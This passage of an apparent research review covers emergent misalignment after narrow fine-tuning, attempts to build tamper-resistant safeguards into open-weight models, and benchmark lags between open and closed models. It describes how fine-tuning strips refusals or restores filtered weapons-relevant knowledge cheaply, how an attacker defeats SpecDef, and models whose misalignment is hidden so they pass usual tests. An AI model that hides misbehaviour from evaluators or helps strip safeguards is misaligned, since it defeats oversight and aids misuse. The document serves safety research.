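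Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how widely the effect occurs by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 faulty datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share afterwards, their score is

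(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no such effect, which is strong evidence that the faulty answers were responsible.

The two extremes are harder to interpret. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left some of its main components untouched, which may have protected it. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

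Results also depend on the questions asked. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but discriminatory answers increased on the larger test. A developer who used only the short test would have missed this increase.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the character it should play. Someone who repeatedly inserts flaws into code is probably malicious in other ways, so the model adopts a malicious persona everywhere. Another is that training changes weights that affect both the narrow task and other behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours a related account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* attributes an argument from simplicity to Wang and colleagues, which is that a general tendency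 to misbehave fits the data with less error and is more stable than one confined to a single subject.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity under instructions that described the same speaker as reckless or as careful. The difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

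These interventions are good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already present in that model. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. But Nadaf's own comparison of insecure code with the teaching version did not reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for models trained on insecure code. If the apparent intent of the data drives the effect, the models trained on insecure code should have given misaligned answers more often.

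*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated manipulations of internal activity that researchers define subjectively. It looks instead at whether the original model already treats the faulty data and the later questions as similar, in which case the spread would be less mysterious.

### Attempts at a cure

Blocking the persona pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This does not matter when the behaviour is unwanted, but it is a serious drawback for a developer who needs the model to learn the useful part of a dataset with some faults. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues report that other constraints on training reduce the misalignment but do not eliminate it. Some interventions only hide it, so the models pass the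 usual tests but misbehave in particular contexts.

Earlier studies had suggested that a little further training on good answers could quickly reverse emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. They reproduced the misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Both the misalignment and the recovery depended heavily on such superficial features of the data.

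Closed developers who sell fine-tuning face part of the same problem, as the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o show, although their service-side safeguards still cover the fine-tuned model. Screening customers' training data is less useful, because refusals can weaken even when every example is harmless, and Domingues and colleagues cite cases of emergent misalignment from data whose individual examples looked harmless. The provider therefore has to test the finished model. With open weights, whoever did the fine-tuning has to do that testing, and because repeated runs on the same data can differ so much, test results for one version are a poor guide to how the next will behave.

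## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive modification

Anyone can run open weights without a hosted service's filters, so only safeguards built into the weights are certain to come with every copy, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken those. To make safeguards last, researchers have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start and training finished models to resist later changes.

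### What tamper resistance means

An attacker with enough data and compute can train a new model from scratch, so no built-in safeguard can make misuse impossible. A safeguard can at most make misuse as difficult as training a comparable model. Casper and colleagues therefore write that practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, express the aim as a formula. Let *θ* be the protected weights, *a* a modification that the attacker can afford, *f* a way of asking questions, and *M* the resulting score on the dangerous skill. The safeguard holds if

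*M*( *a*(*θ*), *f* ) ≤ *τ* for every *a* and every *f*,

where *τ* is the highest tolerable score. Useful abilities must also fall by no more than a set amount, *ε*. Suppose *τ* is 30% and three modifications produce scores of 10%, 10% and 60%. The average of about 27% looks acceptable, but the safeguard has failed, because an attacker needs only one modification that works.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the question is asked. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse 159 harmless geography questions, and the models refused them all. When the researchers instead offered possible answers and asked for a yes or no to each, the models picked the right answer 91% of the time if it was included, compared with 96% for the original model.

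Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in this field, in five groups: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them after modification, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies and descendants. Some tools for staged release are far from ready. A developer could in principle publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Tracing tools such as watermarks in the weights help people identify a model's origin but don't stop anyone from using it.

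### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse when a two-stage filter has removed text about a dangerous subject from its training data. The study focused on biology relevant to weapons and measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless.

1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program searched all the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed.
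2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and estimated whether each was really about the unwanted subject.

The classifier processed less than a tenth of the data, so it used only about 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with more specialised text in a final stage. Their strong filter removed every document flagged by the key terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents in that stage, so the strong filter must have discarded a lot of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but they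 warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers made two stricter versions of the test to measure what the filtered models had failed to learn. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. However, even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original test, because the researchers stopped training at that level. Filtering therefore had much less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

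The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. The likely reason is that a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time, while methods like circuit breaking leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where later training can make it usable again.

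Filtering gives no protection when the user supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if such material is easy to find, people can read it without a model's help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical material, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If so, a model without the relevant knowledge would still be less useful to an attacker.

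### How much retraining a filter withstands

Ten thousand training steps cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that anyone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would add very little to an attacker's costs. They expect obtaining the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier this is.

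In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn the patterns in protein sequences. An attacker would not have to create the missing data, because public databases contain such sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. On other proteins, they improved just as much. Filtering therefore became more effective with scale, although one family of viruses accounted for most of the effect. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

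Safeguards on language models have also failed sooner in other tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model under different settings. Under a harsher setting, it passed 60% on the original WMDP-Bio test after about 126 steps. Under a gentler one, it had reached only 48% after 510. Since the unfiltered model had scored about 50%, a score above 60% means the retraining did more than restore what the filter had removed. It may have taught the model new biology, or how to exploit clues in the questions, a shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues' stricter tests were meant to rule out. Safeguards added to another model after pretraining lasted 20 to 66 steps under the harsher setting, so filtering still did best, but by a smaller margin than in *Deep Ignorance*.

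In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A one-billion-parameter model protected by filtering alone needed only 100,000 tokens. A model can probably improve quickly at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions requires knowing facts.

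Their own method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the required retraining threefold in a model with 113 million parameters and twentyfold in the largest one. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens required for the largest model were only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain it.

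| Experiment | Missing subject | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | Up to 305 million tokens | Filter resisted, on strict tests |
| Rosati and colleagues, same model | Biology relevant to weapons | About 126 steps | Over 60% on the original test |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model |
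| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | $47–79 of processor time | Predicts viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model |

These measures differ too much to give a single figure for how durable filtering is. In both tests of the *Deep Ignorance* models, filtering took more retraining to undo than safeguards added only after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi did not test such safeguards on unfiltered models. Adding a standard one to the filtered version of their largest model raised the retraining needed only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens.

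### Where filtering does little

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its study of gpt-oss's risks before release, found that a data filter had little effect on the model. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to find it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gpt-oss filter missed too much or the model learned the filtered subject from other documents.

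The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of behaviour it targets. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for facts about an advanced technique because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that misses those documents cannot easily work them out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, they suggest, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

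Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering training data can keep whole fields of science or engineering out of a model, but does not work durably for attitudes or narrower scientific topics. A narrow topic may be hard to remove because the surrounding field still contains most of what a model needs to infer it. This could explain why the gpt-oss filter failed, if that filter was too narrow. The failure can't be attributed to the difference between knowledge and attitudes, because Casper and colleagues treat gpt-oss as a case of technical capability.

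### Training against simulated modification

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, which makes it useless for a model that already exists. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method for finished models, called TAR. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard and then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove it. After each simulation, the developer adjusts the weights from which the attack started, so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the method looks for weights *θ* that minimise

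*λ*₁ · average over simulated *a* of *H*( *a*(*θ*) ) + *λ*₂ · *K*(*θ*)

where *H* is low if the attacked model is still safe, *K* is low if the unattacked model keeps its useful abilities, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two.

The choice of *H* was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high error, it learned to produce very large errors in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead hindered the attack throughout. In their own tests, with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps.

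Outside testers got weaker results. Rosati and colleagues retrained a model protected by TAR under five settings. Under the gentlest, its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. Under the other four, it passed 60% within about 130 steps.

The formula helps to explain this. Tamper resistance requires a low score after every modification an attacker has the resources to make, whereas TAR minimises an average over the modifications its developers simulated. If an attacker trains the model in a way they did not simulate, it faces a distribution shift in which the inputs are modifications rather than images. This shift is harsher than those in the image experiments because an attacker can study the published weights and keep trying until something works, whereas nobody designed the sketches to defeat CLIP.

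Proud and Fram also found that protection against one kind of modification did not carry over to another. They trained models to keep refusing after a particular kind of direct edit to the weights. After such edits, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Under fine-tuning, both groups had lost most of their refusals by the first check, after eight steps.

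Casper and colleagues suggest simulating a wider variety of modifications, running such training for longer, or running it during pretraining. The results for suppression during pretraining give the last idea some support. More variety might help against modifications that resemble the simulated ones, but it cannot cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Twenty-one models under the same tests

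Developers of safeguards have mostly chosen their own attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of modification to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. These included harmless fine-tuning, training on harmful examples, and changes to a model's internal activity. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

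For each model and modification, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some modified models complied with every request but could no longer give useful answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

A separate program rated answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most damaging modification. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90, and early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Safety training by the original developer had no consistent effect. It was associated with slightly lower harmfulness after tampering in the Qwen3 family and slightly higher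 harmfulness in Llama 3.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 and made no difference against malicious changes.

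Some defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither of the two defences they tuned kept any model's score below 0.82 against a full attack. Such defences may be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on imperfectly checked data, but they would hardly delay a determined attacker.

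TamperBench measures refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not test models with filtered training data. Their results are strong evidence against the defences they tested, but don't show whether keeping knowledge out of a model works better.

### A mathematical limit

Many defences work by making harmful fine-tuning slow. Rosati and colleagues analysed what determines its speed. In the worst case, the number of steps a standard training method needs grows in proportion to

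( *L* · *d* / *ε* )²

where *d* is the distance from the current weights to ones that do the task, *ε* is the precision the attacker wants, and *L* measures how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Sharp curves force small steps, so a tenfold increase in *L* can mean a hundredfold increase in steps. A defender has little control over *d*, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. That leaves *L*.

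The researchers built a defence, SpecDef, that greatly increases *L* and leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. When the defence was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model before it learned the harmful task, at every setting they tried.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. The defence works by inflating *M*, the most that any layer of the network can stretch its input. An attacker can bring *M* down to its *k*-th root by making the model about *k* times as large. If *M* is 1,000,000 and training works normally at 100, the attacker needs a model three times the size, since 100³ is 1,000,000. Each time the defender squares *M*, this multiple only doubles, so with *M* at 10¹² the attacker needs a model six times the size.

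Under the theorem's assumptions, this applies to any method that protects a model only by slowing its training in this way. Rosati and colleagues still think such methods are useful against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around them. The proof probably matters less for data filtering, because an attacker who can speed up training still needs the data that was filtered out.

### The price in useful abilities

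The protections that last longest also tend to affect neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine made correct answers to biology questions less likely, and adding suppression made them less likely still, although the damage to medicine was far greater.

Filtering also requires someone to decide what to remove. Bengio and colleagues note that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and that the internet's many languages make filtering harder. Filtering works the same way on any subject, and *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filters can also suppress historical events or points of view, and that altering public data can influence models whose developers don't know about the change.

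The trade-off between safety and usefulness is sharpest in cyber security. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses coding to illustrate it, since the same skill serves legitimate programmers and attackers. Most people who use a model at work will never miss advanced virology, but a hospital's security team needs to know how attackers exploit a flaw to find it, judge how urgent it is and check that a fix works. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as hacking and defence, and the filtering experiments on biology, medicine and proteins cannot answer it.

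The nearest evidence comes from Proud and Fram's attempts to remove one programming language, Perl, from a finished model without harming two others, Python and Bash. In one run, the model went from solving 46% of Perl problems to 11% within six training steps, which left hardly any chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs, Bash suffered too much damage before enough Perl had gone. The researchers then added Bash to the skills the training was meant to protect, but it was still damaged too much, too early, in all five new runs. Narrower edits spared the other languages, but eight examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost Perl. Attack and defence in cyber security probably overlap even more than two programming languages do.

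Instead of making one choice for everyone, a developer could make two versions of a model, releasing a filtered version openly and giving vetted users the full one through a hosted service. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, finds that a developer could train the missing subject back in fairly efficiently. Most users might lose very little if the missing subject were biology, but if it were cyber security, defenders would again have to rely on the closed providers that open weights were supposed to let them avoid.

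## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

A security team that prefers an open-weight model to dependence on a closed provider needs to know how much capability it would give up. Researchers usually express this as a capability lag, the time by which open models trail closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from which tests are used and how the lag is calculated.

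### Timing the lag

Researchers measure the lag on a benchmark by picking a score and counting the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that reached new highs on several benchmarks. DeepSeek released the open-weight R1, which matched several of those scores, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

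On a chart of the lag over time, the 4.3-month gap can be plotted at September 2024, when it opened, or at January 2025, when it closed. Using opening dates would bias recent figures downwards, because the only recent gaps of known length are those that open models closed quickly. Using closing dates avoids this bias, and the resulting figure measures how far back we have to go to find a closed model as good as today's best open one. It is not a forecast of how long open models will take to match today's best closed one.

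The average lag over many scores can be longer than the time between a new open model and the closed model it matches, because one open release can match several earlier closed scores at once. If closed models reach 40% on a test in January and 50% in June, and the first open model to reach either score arrives in September with 52%, the lag is three months for the higher score and eight months for the lower one, an average of five and a half months.

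### Public and private tests

A May 2026 analysis applied this method to 17 benchmarks, usually at scores five percentage points apart, and measured about 110 lags. Nine of the benchmarks were public, and the other eight were private, meaning that model developers are not supposed to see the questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

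The simplest explanation for the difference is that public test questions end up in training data and developers of open models filter them out less thoroughly. Developers can also raise scores by choosing training tasks that resemble the test questions. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, but calls it naive to attribute their results to this alone.

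The explanation that matters most for robustness is that closed developers have more varied training data, because they have more money to buy it and more business customers whose use reveals where a model fails. If this is right, open models should do worse on unfamiliar work in general, and the gap may be larger in ordinary use than on private tests. The 17-benchmark analysis presents this explanation as likely but speculative.

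Several weaknesses in the data could also produce part of the difference:

- **Subject.** All three tests in the analysis's "reasoning" category were private. Open models were furthest behind in that category, and without a public reasoning test nobody can tell whether secrecy or subject was responsible.
- **Hosting.** To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often rent open models from other companies instead of using a Chinese developer's own service. Some of these companies run the models with subtle faults, which lowers the scores.
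- **Leaks.** OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and ARC-AGI's puzzles pass through closed companies' interfaces when their models take the test. Both may have raised closed models' scores.
- **Luck.** Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a score early by chance.

All but the first of these would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. The public results also have faults, because many of the older scores came from the developers themselves.

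### The same model on chosen and unchosen tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem in April 2026 by running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on processors it had rented and set up itself. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark. The model was about level with closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests on which the model did badly. The table gives some of CAISI's results in per cent.

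| Test | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
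| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Largely no | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on the science questions and beat it at maths, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since a maths test on which every model scores at least 90% can show only small differences between them.

The hacking challenges are public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 points behind on them too. DeepSeek's report did not include the hacking challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. The gap may therefore depend on whether the developer worked towards a test, rather than on whether the questions are secret. Tuning or narrow training data would explain that better than leaked answers would. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one benchmark, and CAISI estimated the model's score on it from a subset of the challenges.

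CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in another open model two months later. GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on the science questions, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and assumes that

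chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

It then rescales abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore has about a 24% chance of solving a task that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving, and about a 7% chance if GPT-5.5 is the one with a 50% chance.

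Another proposed cause of uneven results is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. A distilled model might learn little beyond the kinds of task its developer asked the stronger model about. The Decoder, a news site, connects Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tests with an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot AI had distilled from Anthropic. Nobody has tested this hypothesis by training the same model with and without distilled data.

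Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook training environments, which are simulated tasks that a program can score. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert therefore thinks open models can keep up in skills that developers can package as environments, such as programming, but will struggle in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more private.

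### General and cyber measurements

Epoch AI's figure of four months comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. They used a lenient rule, counting the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled benchmark data. When they instead required its estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

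Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 is still behind Gemini 3 Pro, but under the lenient rule it may not be, because the uncertainty in each score is several times the two-point difference between them.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It also says that four months may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

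Epoch AI's later results on particular skills show longer lags. *Open-weight models*, its list of findings, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model of October 2026, matched closed models' scores from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

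The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed ones. The first part used 70 short tasks, including 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience and eight for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

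In the second part, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release.

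AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell from these results whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The network had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

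The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open model, which may partly make up for its weaker performance.

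| Measurement | Published | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | May 2026 | Mixed | 4–6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | May 2026 | Mixed | 8–10 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI, lenient and strict rules | May 2026 | Mixed | 4 and 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mixed | About 6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
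| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The newest figures show a shorter lag for one model. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

AISI reports that open models' cyber lag shrank to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025. But the 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag had grown since January 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, likewise read CAISI's results as showing a widening gap.

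These findings can all be right because they cover different skills and dates. AISI measured only cyber skills, in which open models had started 2025 far behind, while R1 had brought them unusually close on other tests. The pessimistic estimates come from May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate of the general lag then fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2.

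The unit matters as well. If closed models improve at a steady speed, then

gap in ability ≈ speed of closed models × lag.

Open models can trail closed ones by fewer months even as the gap in benchmark points grows. If closed models gain 1 point a month and open ones trail by six months, the gap is 6 points. If closed models speed up to 2 points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to 8 points. Defenders need the lag to know how long they have to prepare, while a buyer choosing a model today needs the gap in ability. On Epoch AI's index, both measures rose slightly from an earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

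These lags cover only gaps that open models have already closed. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Open models had still not matched those jumps in July, when UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

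A single ranking can hide the gap between open and closed models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so judging all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. Tests from an earlier era measure skills that most developers have since learned to train, so comparisons based on them tend to show the models as equal.

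### Tasks with less guidance

Two benchmarks from medical research come closer to testing distribution shift. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, each in two versions, with and without a protocol that named the tools, steps and settings. The goal, data and required results were the same in both versions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Closed models | Open models |
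|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 11 | 8 |
| Range with protocol | 0.935–0.994 | 0.497–0.845 |
| Range without protocol | 0.810–0.949 | 0.125–0.658 |
| Average loss | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The open models lost about four times as much on average. Much of this came from tasks with many steps, where the three best open models lost 0.61, compared with 0.14 on tasks that needed only one tool.

However, the open models were much smaller than the leading ones. Zhong and colleagues ran them locally, and the largest had 122 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. All the models ran in a framework built on Anthropic's agent software, which may have suited some better than others. Zhong and colleagues also ran each model only once per version, though a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

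Judging effective robustness requires open and closed models with similar scores on the ordinary version. This comparison has no such pair, because the best open model scored 0.845 with the protocol and the worst closed model scored 0.935. The open models' larger losses may therefore be what any model of that ability would suffer. Raw losses also understate the decline of models near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 0.994 to 0.949, but its error rate increased more than eightfold.

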